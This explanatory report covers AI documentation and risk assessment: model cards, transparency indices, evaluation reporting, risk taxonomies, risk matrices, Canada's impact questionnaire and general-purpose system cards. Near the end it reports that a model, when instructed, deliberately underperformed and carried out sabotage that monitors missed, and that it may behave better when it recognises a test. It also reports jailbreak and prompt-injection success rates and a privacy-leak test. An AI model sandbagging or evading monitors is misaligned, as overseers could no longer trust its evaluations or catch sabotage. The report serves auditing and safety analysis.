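In the second batch, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the control group showed no significant change. In the first and larger batch, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% for the controls, so the effect was about zero. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but this isn't very convincing, because the three weeks after the second upload also included Thanksgiving. The experiment covered only 42 models and its two batches gave conflicting results, so it doesn't establish whether cards increase downloads.

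Even a clear increase in downloads would not show that cards make the use of models safer, because a download count does not record whether anyone read the card or what they did with the model. A good list of out-of-scope uses should also deter some people, so a card that prevented misuse might well reduce downloads.

Auditors also can't treat a full card as reliable evidence that a model performs well. Kadasi and colleagues ranked their 500 models by card completeness and compared this with rankings by downloads and performance, using Spearman correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Models with more downloads tended to have fuller cards, perhaps because their developers have more reason to write them. That correlation was fairly strong, at 0.62. The correlation between completeness and performance was only 0.02 to 0.23, depending on the test data.

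Bhat and colleagues built DocML to prompt developers directly. It is an add-on for the notebook software in which many data scientists write and run code. It shows the sections of a model card in a panel beside the code, explains each section when the user points at it, and links to good examples. It shows a warning if any section is still empty when the user exports the card. It also links sections of the card to the code they describe, so that the user can check one against the other.

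In a trial with 16 experienced notebook users, eight used the DocML tool and eight did not. Everyone learned about model cards beforehand and received an incomplete card. They then had about 20 minutes for each of two tasks: choosing a model and completing its documentation, and building a new model and updating the card to match. Three of the eight DocML users and none of the other group added something about ethics, such as that the model used race as an input. However, because of a technical fault, one of the three got access to the tool only at the end. The sample was also very small. If DocML had no effect and three of the 16 were going to write about ethics anyway, there was a one in ten chance that all three would be in the DocML group.

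The researchers had also planted three errors in the card, each of which contradicted the code. The DocML users corrected 9 of a possible 24 errors, and the other group corrected 10. Prompts may therefore help people fill in missing entries, but this trial provides no evidence that they help people correct false ones.

### Uninformative entries

A keyword search cannot detect an uninformative entry, so it would count a "Limitations" section as present even if the section said only "this model may have limitations". Bhat and colleagues originally wanted to grade how well each document described matters such as the model's scope, but their raters disagreed too often, so they recorded only whether each topic appeared. Their percentages therefore also overstate how much useful information the documents contained.

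One model card described its model as a "Dutch pre-trained BERT model" (BERT is a type of language model). A reader can learn from this that the model is meant for Dutch text, but not whether it suits news, reviews or transcribed speech. By contrast, Nvidia's card for PeopleNet, a model that finds people, bags and faces in images, gives the exact input image size. It also lists conditions in which the model may fail, including objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, objects more than 20% hidden, and darkness. An auditor could test each of these.

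The entries on ethics were often shallow. One company wrote that it had tried to avoid bias by leaving demographic data out of its model, but it did not specify which data it had left out or whether it had checked the results for bias from other sources. Fewer than 10% of the documents described a process for reducing ethical risks or included measurements to support their claims about ethics.

Missing details can make a model hard to use. In the 2025 sentiment study, 23% of the models had output labels such as "Label0" and "Label1", with no explanation of which meant positive and which negative.

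*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, July 2025) checked ten model cards against 43 requirements, drawn mainly from 26 guidelines on AI ethics. Earlier studies had praised five of the cards, and the other five belonged to models that were trending on Hugging Face in early 2025. Together, the five praised cards covered 13 of the requirements, and the five trending cards covered 11. The original model-card template covers only 20, so a developer who filled in every field would still leave more than half of the requirements unaddressed. Some of the requirements, such as a procedure for handling liability claims, are a lot to expect from a short technical document.

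Puhlfürß and colleagues recorded some content on risk in four of the five praised cards and two of the five trending ones. On close reading, they found mentions of bias and weak performance but no comprehensive risk assessment. Counting every card that mentions risk would therefore overstate how many assess it thoroughly. Ten cards are too few to estimate how often a comprehensive assessment is missing, but the sample leaned towards good cards, so a larger one is unlikely to look much better.

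### The largest developers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers the companies behind the best-known general-purpose models, which it calls foundation models. The December 2025 edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each. The indicators cover how the company built its main model, the model itself, and what happens after release. They cover much more than a model card does, and the researchers gave credit for information wherever the company had published it.

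Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, with help from an AI agent that searched for documents. Two researchers separately scored each indicator and agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores. The companies could then respond, which raised the average score by almost ten points. A low score can therefore partly reflect how little effort a company put into responding.

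Companies scored an average of 40.69 out of 100 for transparency, according to the summary page for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Amazon, scored nothing for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture, which belongs in the first field of a model card. Most companies published tests of capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test data.

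Most of the 2025 result can't be compared with the averages of 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024, because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The mix of companies also changed. Four of the 13 were new to the index and scored 14 to 32, while the nine that returned averaged about 49. Some of the decline since 2024 is real. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM reports that 30% of contacted companies agreed to submit a report, down from 74%.

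The indicators were changed partly to stop rewarding uninformative answers. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point by describing its model's capabilities only as "text generation". Now it must list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. The index can therefore identify some uninformative entries as well as missing ones, but doing so takes a team of researchers a year. The index does not test whether a company's statements are true.

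### False entries and unrepeatable results

Kadasi and colleagues came closest to checking whether entries were true. They ran the sentiment models on three standard datasets and compared the resulting F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, with those on the cards. About 88% of the models with a usable score did worse than their cards reported, and the researchers concluded that the developers had overstated performance.

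The 88% figure is a good reason for buyers to run their own tests, but it does not prove that any particular card entry is false. Almost none of the cards gave details of the evaluation data, so the researchers had to use other datasets from similar fields. A model can do well on product reviews and badly on tweets without any false statement on its card. One of the researchers' examples of poor performance is a model for German text, which ranked 266th out of 500 on the easier part of a set of English tweets. The missing details about evaluation data can also conceal a false entry.

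In June 2026 Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, measured how often published results lack the details needed to check them. They collected about 102,000 results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. To decide what should accompany a result, they reviewed 52 papers and interviewed 12 people who run evaluations, build AI products or work on policy. Their software then matched the different names that sources use for the same model or benchmark, and gave every score a path with up to five levels. For example, a report that GPT-5 scored 0.994 "on MATH" has this path:

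| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A named collection that presents several benchmarks together | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One test with its own data and scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced mathematics |
| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

The path shows that the score applies to one part of one test. Without it, a reader might compare the 0.994 with another model's score on different questions.

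The software also attaches four signals to the results:

- *Reproducibility* flags missing settings that someone would need to run the test again. The basic ones are the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer.
- *Reporting completeness* is the share of 28 fields for which the software has information, including the benchmark's purpose and known limitations.
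- *Provenance* identifies who reported the result, and in particular whether it was the model's developer or an outside party.
- *Comparability* flags scores that differ by more than 5% between organisations or between versions of the test set-up, and lists the settings that differ.

Of 50,461 entries, each a model paired with a full path, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to reproduce the result. The temperature was missing from 93.9% and the maximum length from 95.6%. Benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, need further settings, and two of these were missing from every entry. For 180 combinations of model and benchmark, Reuel and colleagues had reports from both the developers and outsiders. On average, the developers gave 0.0% of the basic settings and the outsiders gave 16.6%. An auditor can run a test without knowing the original settings, but if the score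 is lower than the published one, the auditor cannot tell whether the published figure was wrong or the settings were different.

The median benchmark had a completeness score of 10.7%, or about 3 of the 28 fields. The documentation is probably more complete than this, because the software takes much of its information from automatically generated benchmark descriptions, which it had for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. A developer may have explained a benchmark's limitations in a paper that the software never processed. The score also measures whether information is present, so it is no better than the earlier counts at finding uninformative entries.

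A second report of the same result is one of the few ways to detect a false score without running the test. Such reports are rare: Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark had results from only one party, usually not the developer. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of combinations on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general ones and 0.8% on safety ones. But outsiders can make mistakes too, and when there is only one report, readers have no other result to compare it with.

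Several organisations had reported the same metric in 181 groups of results, and in 94 of these (51.9%) the scores differed by more than the 5% threshold. But among all combinations of model and benchmark with reports from more than one party, only 7.2% exceeded the threshold.

The threshold is also crude, because it is the same for every benchmark and ignores chance. On a test with 30 questions, a model that gets two more right on a second attempt raises its score by 6.7 percentage points, which is enough to trigger the flag. Different prompts or settings can also change a score by that much. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate a score, not proof that either organisation published a false one. To find out, an auditor would have to get the missing settings from both organisations and run the test again.

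## How a standardised risk assessment is structured

A standardised risk assessment is meant to lead to a decision about whether a model is safe enough to use, whereas a developer can fill in every field of a model card without making that decision. Published methods group and name their steps differently, but most cover the same eight steps.

| Step | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Describe the system and its use | Model card, contracts, deployment plans | A statement of what the system does, who uses it and whom it affects |
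| 2. Identify harms | The description and a standard list of harms | The harms that could plausibly occur in this use |
| 3. Rate likelihood and severity | The harms, test results, records of past incidents | A rating for each harm |
| 4. Compare with a tolerance | The ratings and the amount of risk the organisation has agreed to accept | The harms that need treatment |
| 5. Choose safeguards | Those harms, the available options and their costs | A plan that names a person responsible for each safeguard |
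| 6. State the residual risk | The plan and evidence that the safeguards work | A new rating for each harm with the safeguards in place |
| 7. Sign off | The whole record | A named person's decision to proceed, make changes or stop |
| 8. Set a review | The decision and any changes the organisation expects | A date, and events that trigger an earlier review |

At the hospital where sepsis is rare and 68% of the model's alerts are false, one possible harm is that nurses stop responding to alerts. The assessors estimate that this would delay treatment for five patients a year, and the hospital's tolerance is one. They consider raising the alert threshold, but the model would then miss more cases of sepsis, which they would have to list and rate as another harm. Instead, they arrange for a specialist nurse to check each alert before it reaches the ward.

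With this safeguard they expect two delayed treatments a year. This residual risk is still above the tolerance. The medical director can ask for another safeguard, refuse to use the model, or accept the excess risk in writing. If the hospital goes ahead, it repeats the assessment after a year, or sooner if the vendor releases a new version.

The hospital should set its risk tolerance before anyone rates the harms, so that the team can't set it just above the ratings. Developers of general-purpose models often use a dangerous-capability threshold for the same purpose.

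### Lists of harms

Assessors working from memory tend to list the harms they already know about. A standard list prompts them to consider others. It also gives each harm a fixed name, so a reader can tell whether two assessments covered the same harms. Assessors still have to judge how likely and serious each harm is, since that depends on the system and its use.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) counts at least 74 AI risk taxonomies, which are standard lists of risks arranged into categories. The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database that now holds over 1,700 risks collected from published frameworks. Users can sort the entries by cause (for example, whether a person or the AI system caused the harm, and whether anyone intended it) or by domain, such as privacy or misinformation.

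The repository is more practical for checking a list of risks the team has already drafted than as the list itself. No team could usefully rate 1,700 risks for one product, and many entries describe much the same harm. If the team's list has no misinformation risks, for example, the team can check whether it has overlooked any.

Eticas, which audits AI systems, released version 3 of its risk taxonomy in July 2026. The taxonomy has 70 active subcategories in 10 categories. Each subcategory has a permanent identifier, a definition and a list of "mechanisms", the ways the risk can arise. Eticas also matches its entries to those in 18 other frameworks.

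Galdon Clavell and colleagues think the hard part of an audit is getting from the name of a risk to a grade, and they work through one example in full. The risk is that a model reveals personal information, and the mechanism is that someone enters an email address and the model later discloses it to another person. The results come from a public benchmark that researchers ran on a March 2023 version of GPT-4. They gave the model zero, then one, then three demonstrations of itself leaking an address.

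| Demonstrations | Trials in which the model leaked the address | Severity, from 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1 |
| One | 51% | 4 |
| Three | 84% | 5 |

Eticas grades the subcategory by its worst result, so this model gets an E, the lowest grade. It also gets the flag "systemic" because two of the three tests reached severity 3 or above. The average leak rate of 45% would not show that the model refused a plain request but complied after one demonstration.

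The severity bands differ between mechanisms. Severity 5 starts at a leak rate of 60% for an address that a user typed in, but at 30% for personal data that the model memorised during training. The threshold for memorised data is lower because a user who types in an address has some awareness of the exposure, while a person whose details were in the training data has none.

The drawback of grading by the worst result is that the grade depends on how thoroughly the auditor tested the system. Without the three-demonstration test, the highest severity would have been 4. Grades for two systems are therefore comparable only if the auditors ran the same tests. Eticas has disclosed its thresholds for this example but keeps most of the others private, so outsiders can't recalculate its other grades.

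Galdon Clavell and colleagues also match this risk to entries in seven other frameworks, including a provision of the EU's AI Act on confidentiality attacks, and argue that one test can provide evidence for all seven. That would save auditors a lot of repeated work if the bodies behind those frameworks accept the matches. A more certain benefit is that the taxonomy shows where tests are missing. It lists leaks between customers who share a system as another mechanism, and the entry shows that Eticas does not yet have a test for it.

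### Learning from past incidents

A team may read "privacy breach" on a list of risks and not see how one could happen in its own product. Records of real failures are more concrete, but someone has to find the relevant ones. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a tool for finding them, built using 2,034 recorded AI incidents and 10,443 product descriptions.

A language model, GPT-4o, first labels every product and incident with eight features, such as the type of technology, the field of use and the kind of user. RiskLens then scores how relevant each incident is to the product:

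relevance = σ(β₁m₁ + β₂m₂ + … + β₈m₈ + β_text × similarity + b)

Here m is 1 if the product and the incident share a feature and 0 otherwise, and β is the weight of that feature. "Similarity" measures how alike the two descriptions are, b is a constant, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Tang and colleagues fitted the weights to 50,000 pairs of products and incidents that GPT-4o had rated for relevance. A shared type of technology has the largest weight (1.178), followed by a shared field of use (1.058).

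For Fryda, a digital wallet that stores receipts, RiskLens returned an incident in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations. A search based only on similar wording returned a dispute over the images used to train Adobe's image generator. The chatbot incident is more useful to the wallet's developers, who might not have found it by looking only at failures of other wallets.

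In 246 comparisons of this kind, GPT-4o preferred the RiskLens suggestion 86.2% of the time. GPT-4o had also rated the pairs used to fit the weights, which makes this result weaker evidence. The researchers judged 50 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them. The tool also won 128 of 150 comparisons on products that appeared after its training data ended.

Tang and colleagues then asked 21 people with AI experience, mostly graduate students and researchers, to draw a plan for assessing a product's risks, use RiskLens, and revise the plan. Participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including completeness and clarity. One said, "at first my judgment was just like a gut feeling", and described using the incident reports to justify it. But nobody independent rated the plans, and the study had no control group, so spending the same time thinking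 about the product without RiskLens might also have improved the plans.

The participants helped most by pointing out what the eight features left out. One observed that an incident involving data collected without consent may not apply to a company that already has its users' informed consent. The researchers added 13 features, including existing safeguards, vulnerable groups and the country concerned. The updated tool won 91.4% of its comparisons, up from 86.2%, but the researchers had also changed the judging criteria, so the rise does not measure how much the tool improved.

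Incident records can help a team identify harms, but they are a poor basis for estimating likelihood. They include only failures that somebody noticed and reported, and they seldom record how many people used the product without trouble.

### Why multiplying ranks misleads

Many organisations rate the severity and likelihood of each harm from 1 to 5, then multiply the two numbers. They show the 25 possible combinations in a grid called a risk matrix, usually coloured from green to red.

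Suppose the five severity levels mean 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 people harmed, and the five likelihood levels mean a 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 30% and 90% chance of the event each year. Each cell below gives the score, followed in brackets by the expected number of people harmed per year. That expected number is the number of people harmed multiplied by the probability.

| | Likelihood 1 (0.1%) | Likelihood 2 (1%) | Likelihood 3 (10%) | Likelihood 4 (30%) | Likelihood 5 (90%) |
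|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 5 (10,000) | 5 (10) | 10 (100) | 15 (1,000) | 20 (3,000) | 25 (9,000) |
| Severity 4 (1,000) | 4 (1) | 8 (10) | 12 (100) | 16 (300) | 20 (900) |
| Severity 3 (100) | 3 (0.1) | 6 (1) | 9 (10) | 12 (30) | 15 (90) |
| Severity 2 (10) | 2 (0.01) | 4 (0.1) | 6 (1) | 8 (3) | 10 (9) |
| Severity 1 (1) | 1 (0.001) | 2 (0.01) | 3 (0.1) | 4 (0.3) | 5 (0.9) |

A risk with severity 5 and likelihood 1 scores 5 and is expected to harm an average of 10 people a year. A risk with severity 2 and likelihood 4 scores 8 but is expected to harm an average of only 3. If the organisation treats every risk that scores 6 or more, it will spend money on the smaller risk and accept the larger one. Risks with equal scores can also differ greatly. Two of the cells score 10, but the expected harm is 100 people in one and 9 in the other.

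The error arises because ranks give only an order. Severity 5 means 10,000 times as many people as severity 1, but multiplying the ranks treats it as five times as bad. Adding the ranks would work if every step on both scales multiplied the quantity by the same factor. In this example, the top two steps in likelihood are each only threefold, so adding gives both of the first two harms a 6. Multiplying the number of people by the probability is safer.

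An organisation can reasonably base a decision on something other than expected harm. It may, for example, care more about a small chance of harming 10,000 people than about near-certain harm to ten. That preference would be a reason to prioritise the severity 5 risk, which the matrix ranks lower.

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, possibly under 10%. A matrix can do worse than choosing at random when the severe hazards are also the rare ones, which is a serious problem because small accidents are usually much more common than disasters. Cox also pointed out that two people can reasonably put the same risk in different cells.

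Defenders of the matrix argue that it gets people from different departments to discuss the same risks, and that a shared scale helps them treat similar risks alike. They can also point out that few teams have good enough data to estimate probabilities. These are good reasons to hold the discussion and define the levels clearly, but none of them requires multiplying ranks. A team without reliable probabilities can still agree, for instance, that every harm at severity 5 goes to senior management.

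### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal government scores risk by adding points rather than multiplying ranks. A department that wants to use software to make or support administrative decisions about people must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points |
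|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* cover consultation and safeguards and produce a mitigation score of up to 77. An earlier edition was smaller, with 51 risk questions worth up to 126 points and 34 mitigation questions worth up to 46.

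Most of the scored questions have a fixed set of answers. In the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), for example, the options for the effects of a decision are "reversible", "likely reversible", "difficult to reverse" and "irreversible". Respondents also rate how long the effects could last and how much the decision could affect people's rights, health and finances. They do not separately estimate how likely each effect is.

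The scoring rule has three parts:

- If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the current score equals the raw impact score.
- If the mitigation score is 80% or more, the department deducts 15% from the raw impact score.
- The current score, as a percentage of the maximum raw score, determines the level: I (0% to 25%), II (26% to 50%), III (51% to 75%) or IV (76% to 100%).

These levels are risk tiers, because each one carries its own list of required safeguards.

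A Canadian system for extending foreign students' study permits shows how the rule works. Immigration News Canada's *Canada's New Automation Tool To Fast-Track Study Permit Extensions* (2025) describes it using the immigration department's published assessment. The system is a decision tree that applies a series of simple tests to each application. It can approve a routine applicant's eligibility, but it cannot refuse anyone or recommend refusal. It passes all other cases to an officer, and an officer makes the final decision on every application.

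The department reported a raw impact score of 58 and a mitigation score of 69. With the May 2026 maximums, the calculation is:

1. The mitigation threshold is 0.80 × 77 = 61.6. The score of 69 is higher, so the deduction applies.
2. The current score is 58 × 0.85 = 49.3.
3. As a percentage of the maximum, that is 49.3 / 169 = 29.2%, which falls in Level II.

The department also reported Level II. Its assessment dates from November 2025, so the maximums may have been slightly different, but it can't have used the older edition, in which the highest possible mitigation score was 46. Without the deduction, the score would have been 58 out of 169, or 34.3%, which is also Level II. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for an older system that helps manage a claims workload lists a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. That department got no deduction, but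 its system was still in Level I.

The study permit system could approve a student who is not eligible, although Immigration News Canada suggests that a mistake would probably only delay an application, since the system cannot refuse one. Officers can overturn an approval if they find contradictory information during criminal or security checks, but the department does not show them the system's rules or analysis. The questionnaire covers both errors, because respondents have to rate the impact of people being "wrongfully included or overlooked".

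Anyone with a department's answers and the point values can recalculate its score, which is a real advantage for an auditor. The rule also has some odd effects:

- The deduction is all or nothing. A department with a raw score of 90 and a mitigation score of 61 is in Level III, at 53%. With one more mitigation point it drops to Level II, at 45%.
- Low scores in some areas can offset high scores in others. A system with the maximum score for impact, decision and algorithm, and no points elsewhere, would have 75 points out of 169 and would be in Level II. No real system is likely to have that exact profile, but the example shows how a total can dilute a severe harm. Eticas avoids this by using the worst result.
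- Respondents who do not know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. For a question about safeguards this is cautious, because the department gets no credit. For a question about risk it is the opposite, because ignorance lowers the score.

An auditor should therefore look closely at answers that the department could not support with evidence when it gave them.

The level determines which rules a system must follow. The version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* that applied before June 2025 allowed Level I and II systems to make decisions without direct human involvement, but required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. Level III systems also needed approval from the department's most senior official, and Level IV systems from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The government amended the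 directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* requires outside expert review for Levels II to IV.

Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, and they publish the final result. They must also review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. Only a new assessment can lower a system's level; carrying out the safeguards that the level requires does not.

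### Frameworks without scores

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) chose a much looser design for its AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and has no points or levels. It describes outcomes that an organisation should achieve, grouped into four functions:

- *Govern* covers responsibilities, policies, risk tolerance and the schedule for reviews.
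- *Map* covers the system's purpose and setting, the people it affects, and the likelihood and size of possible impacts.
- *Measure* covers the choice of metrics, testing, and tracking of risks over time.
- *Manage* covers which risks to treat first, how to treat them, what residual risk remains, and whether to go ahead at all.

Together the functions cover all eight steps, but NIST leaves the organisation to choose its own scales and risk tolerance. Two banks could follow the framework carefully, assess the same credit-scoring model, and reach opposite decisions because one accepts more risk. Galdon Clavell and colleagues complain that NIST's framework and others like it are too abstract for an auditor to work out what to test. The criticism is fair if the auditor needs a test plan, but NIST designed the framework for organisations of every size and sector, and fixed questions would be difficult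 to fit to all of them.

In 2025, ISO and the IEC, its partner body for electrical standards, published ISO/IEC 42005, which gives guidance on assessing how an AI system could affect individuals, groups and society, as distinct from the risks to the organisation that runs it. It covers when to carry out an assessment, who should take part, what to record and who should approve the result. Assessors consider benefits as well as harms, and foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Organisations cannot be certified against the standard because it contains recommendations, not requirements. It supports ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI that allows certification and includes impact assessment among its controls.

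| | Canada's questionnaire | NIST's framework | ISO/IEC 42005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Compulsory for federal departments | Voluntary | Voluntary guidance |
| Identifying harms | Fixed questions | The organisation identifies its own | The organisation identifies its own, along with benefits and misuse |
| Rating | Points that add up to one of four levels | The organisation's own scales | The organisation's own scales |
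| Tolerance | No score rules a system out, but higher levels need more safeguards | The organisation sets it | The organisation sets thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses |
| Review | On a schedule and after changes in function or scope | At intervals the organisation sets | At intervals and after changes the organisation defines |

Canada's method is the easiest to audit, because the auditor can check each answer and redo the sum. The other two methods first require the auditor to judge whether the organisation's own scales and risk tolerance are reasonable. However, Canada's method suits only systems that help a government make decisions about its clients.

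### A one-page card or a full report

A completed assessment can be too long or technical for the people who have to act on it. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) designed a short visual summary and compared it with a full report. They first held three focus groups with 12 people to find out what the card should contain. The card gives the system's purpose and legal risk category at the top, followed by its benefits, its risks with a safeguard beside each, its data and models, and a contact for complaints.

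The researchers then recruited 235 people in the United States: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public chosen to match the population by age, sex and race. Each person read about two imaginary supermarket systems, one that identified shoppers by their faces at the checkout and one that read number plates in the car park. They used the card for one system and the report for the other. After reading about each system, they wrote an email of 50 to 250 words arguing for or against it. Two of the researchers rated the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

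| | Developers | Compliance experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email quality with the report | 2.17 | 2.31 | 1.91 |
| Email quality with the card | 3.53 | 3.59 | 2.92 |
| Time with the report | 7 min 40 s | 9 min 55 s | 6 min 34 s |
| Time with the card | 6 min 5 s | 7 min 24 s | 5 min 26 s |
| Preferred the card | 58% | 58% | 70% |

With the card, all three groups finished 17% to 25% sooner, and the quality of each group's emails rose by more than a full point on the scale, a large gain. This is good evidence that a short summary helps people write a brief, specific argument about a system.

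The study is weaker evidence about how well people judge risk, because participants could support or oppose either system and the researchers did not mark any recommendation as right or wrong. The highest rating went to emails that covered matters such as risks, data, benefits and safeguards, which the card lists as separate items. Compliance experts, whose work is closest to an auditor's, averaged 3.26 arguments per email with the card and 2.95 with the report, so most of their improvement must have come from something other than making more arguments.

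Some participants found that the card had too little detail for a complex decision, and one compliance expert preferred the report because it allowed a thorough analysis. Bogucka and colleagues agree that a card cannot replace a detailed report when someone has to prove compliance. Their card includes a QR code that links to the full report.

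## System cards and risk reports for general-purpose models

Each of the supermarket systems in that study did one job, so a single page could list most of its risks. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many tasks that its developer did not list. Developers usually describe such a model in a system card, a longer document that covers the model and its safeguards and reports safety tests. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered 22 recent model and system cards containing about 476,000 words. The cards averaged more than 21,000 words, whereas Mitchell and colleagues had pictured one or two pages.

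### Why the original card fits badly

The intended-use field depends on the model having a short list of tasks. Jigsaw could write that its toxicity classifier was meant to support human moderators. OpenAI has no such list for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026 and tested on programming, health questions, web browsing and office work. For a model like this, the out-of-scope uses become requests that the model must refuse, and the developer has to test whether it refuses them.

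Error rates are harder to summarise too. A hospital could read all four error rates for the sepsis model from one confusion matrix. A language model has a different failure rate for every kind of request, and an attacker can keep trying. If a harmful request succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If attempts are independent, a model that resists 99% of single attempts has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100. Real attackers also learn from the model's answers, so they may succeed more often. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how often the model resists all of n attacks, for different values of n.

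The original card also leaves out safeguards that are not part of the model, such as the classifiers developers run alongside a language model to screen requests and answers. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, examined several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with the same underlying model but different safeguards. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version without the classifiers rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening, but every version with the full production safeguards refused them. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in the test.

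Readers need clearly labelled results for both the bare model and the finished product. The bare model's results alone would have made the product look more dangerous than it was, and the finished product's results alone would have hidden that one of its two layers of protection was barely working.

According to *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), Meta formalised the system card on a similar argument, that risk arises in the complete product rather than in the model alone. Meta has published 22 cards for systems such as those that rank posts on Facebook and Instagram. They are written for ordinary users and have little in common with the long safety reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also call system cards.

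### A walk through the GPT-6 Astra card

OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September 2026. Its contents list shows where the company put its effort.

| Section | First page | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety overview | 4 | Seven headline findings |
| 2. Model data and training | 6 | The kinds of data and training, in general terms |
| 3. Internal deployment | 7 | Safeguards on OpenAI's own use of the model |
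| 4. Model safety | 7 | Responses to harmful requests, including requests from teenagers and requests with images |
| 5. Robustness | 13 | Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals) and prompt injections (malicious instructions, often hidden in material the model reads) |
| 6. Health | 17 | Answers to questions about physical and mental health |
| 7. Hallucinations | 19 | False statements, including in conversations that users flagged |
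| 8. Alignment | 20 | Whether the model obeys restrictions and avoids deceiving users |
| 9. Monitorability | 43 | Whether monitors can detect misbehaviour |
| 10. Preparedness | 71 | Dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them |

The section on training data gives less detail than Mitchell and colleagues asked for. OpenAI writes that it used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information, but an auditor can't test these claims. The section on internal deployment has no counterpart in the original card and is far more specific. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model, ran an alignment test that could block internal use, and monitored all use of the model with tools. The monitoring system alerts staff, who can stop the work. OpenAI also paused internal projects that did not yet meet these rules. An auditor could ask for the alert log and the list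 of paused projects.

OpenAI built the main model safety tests from conversations that its existing models had handled badly, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use. It ran these tests without system-level safeguards, but ran the tests for teenagers with the teenage protections switched on. The two sets of scores are not directly comparable, because only the second measures the model together with its safeguards. OpenAI warns that readers should not generally compare its results with scores in earlier cards, because its policies, test data and grading methods change.

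For prompt injections hidden in outside material, OpenAI reports that the average success rate of the defence rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. Failures therefore fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%, so about two in every 1,000 such attacks would still succeed. OpenAI took half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacking model that it had not used in training, to check that the model could resist more than the attackers it was trained against.

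Alignment and monitorability fill about 50 of the first 70 pages. The alignment results were mostly good. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But it was harder to monitor. Monitors read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. When testers instructed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and OpenAI's internal monitors sometimes missed its sabotage.

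This second result makes the first less reassuring, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. OpenAI lists this awareness as a limitation. Six days after publication, it added that observing no failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

That was one of six entries in the card's change log by 29 September. In another, OpenAI corrected its health scores because it had set up the tests wrongly. An auditor who cites a system card should therefore record the version's date as well as the model's name.

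### How threshold-based assessment works

In the Preparedness section, OpenAI assesses the model by its dangerous capabilities. The method has six steps:

1. *Threat scenario.* The assessors describe who might cause severe harm with the model, and how. For example, a person with basic scientific training might want to make a known biological weapon but be unable to work out why a laboratory procedure keeps failing.
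2. *Dangerous-capability test.* They measure whether the model can help at the point where that person would otherwise get stuck, for instance by setting it laboratory problems to solve.
3. *Threshold.* Before testing, they decide what level of performance would be a warning sign.
4. *Tier.* They use the test results and other evidence to assign the model a level.
5. *Safeguards.* The level determines the protections the model needs.
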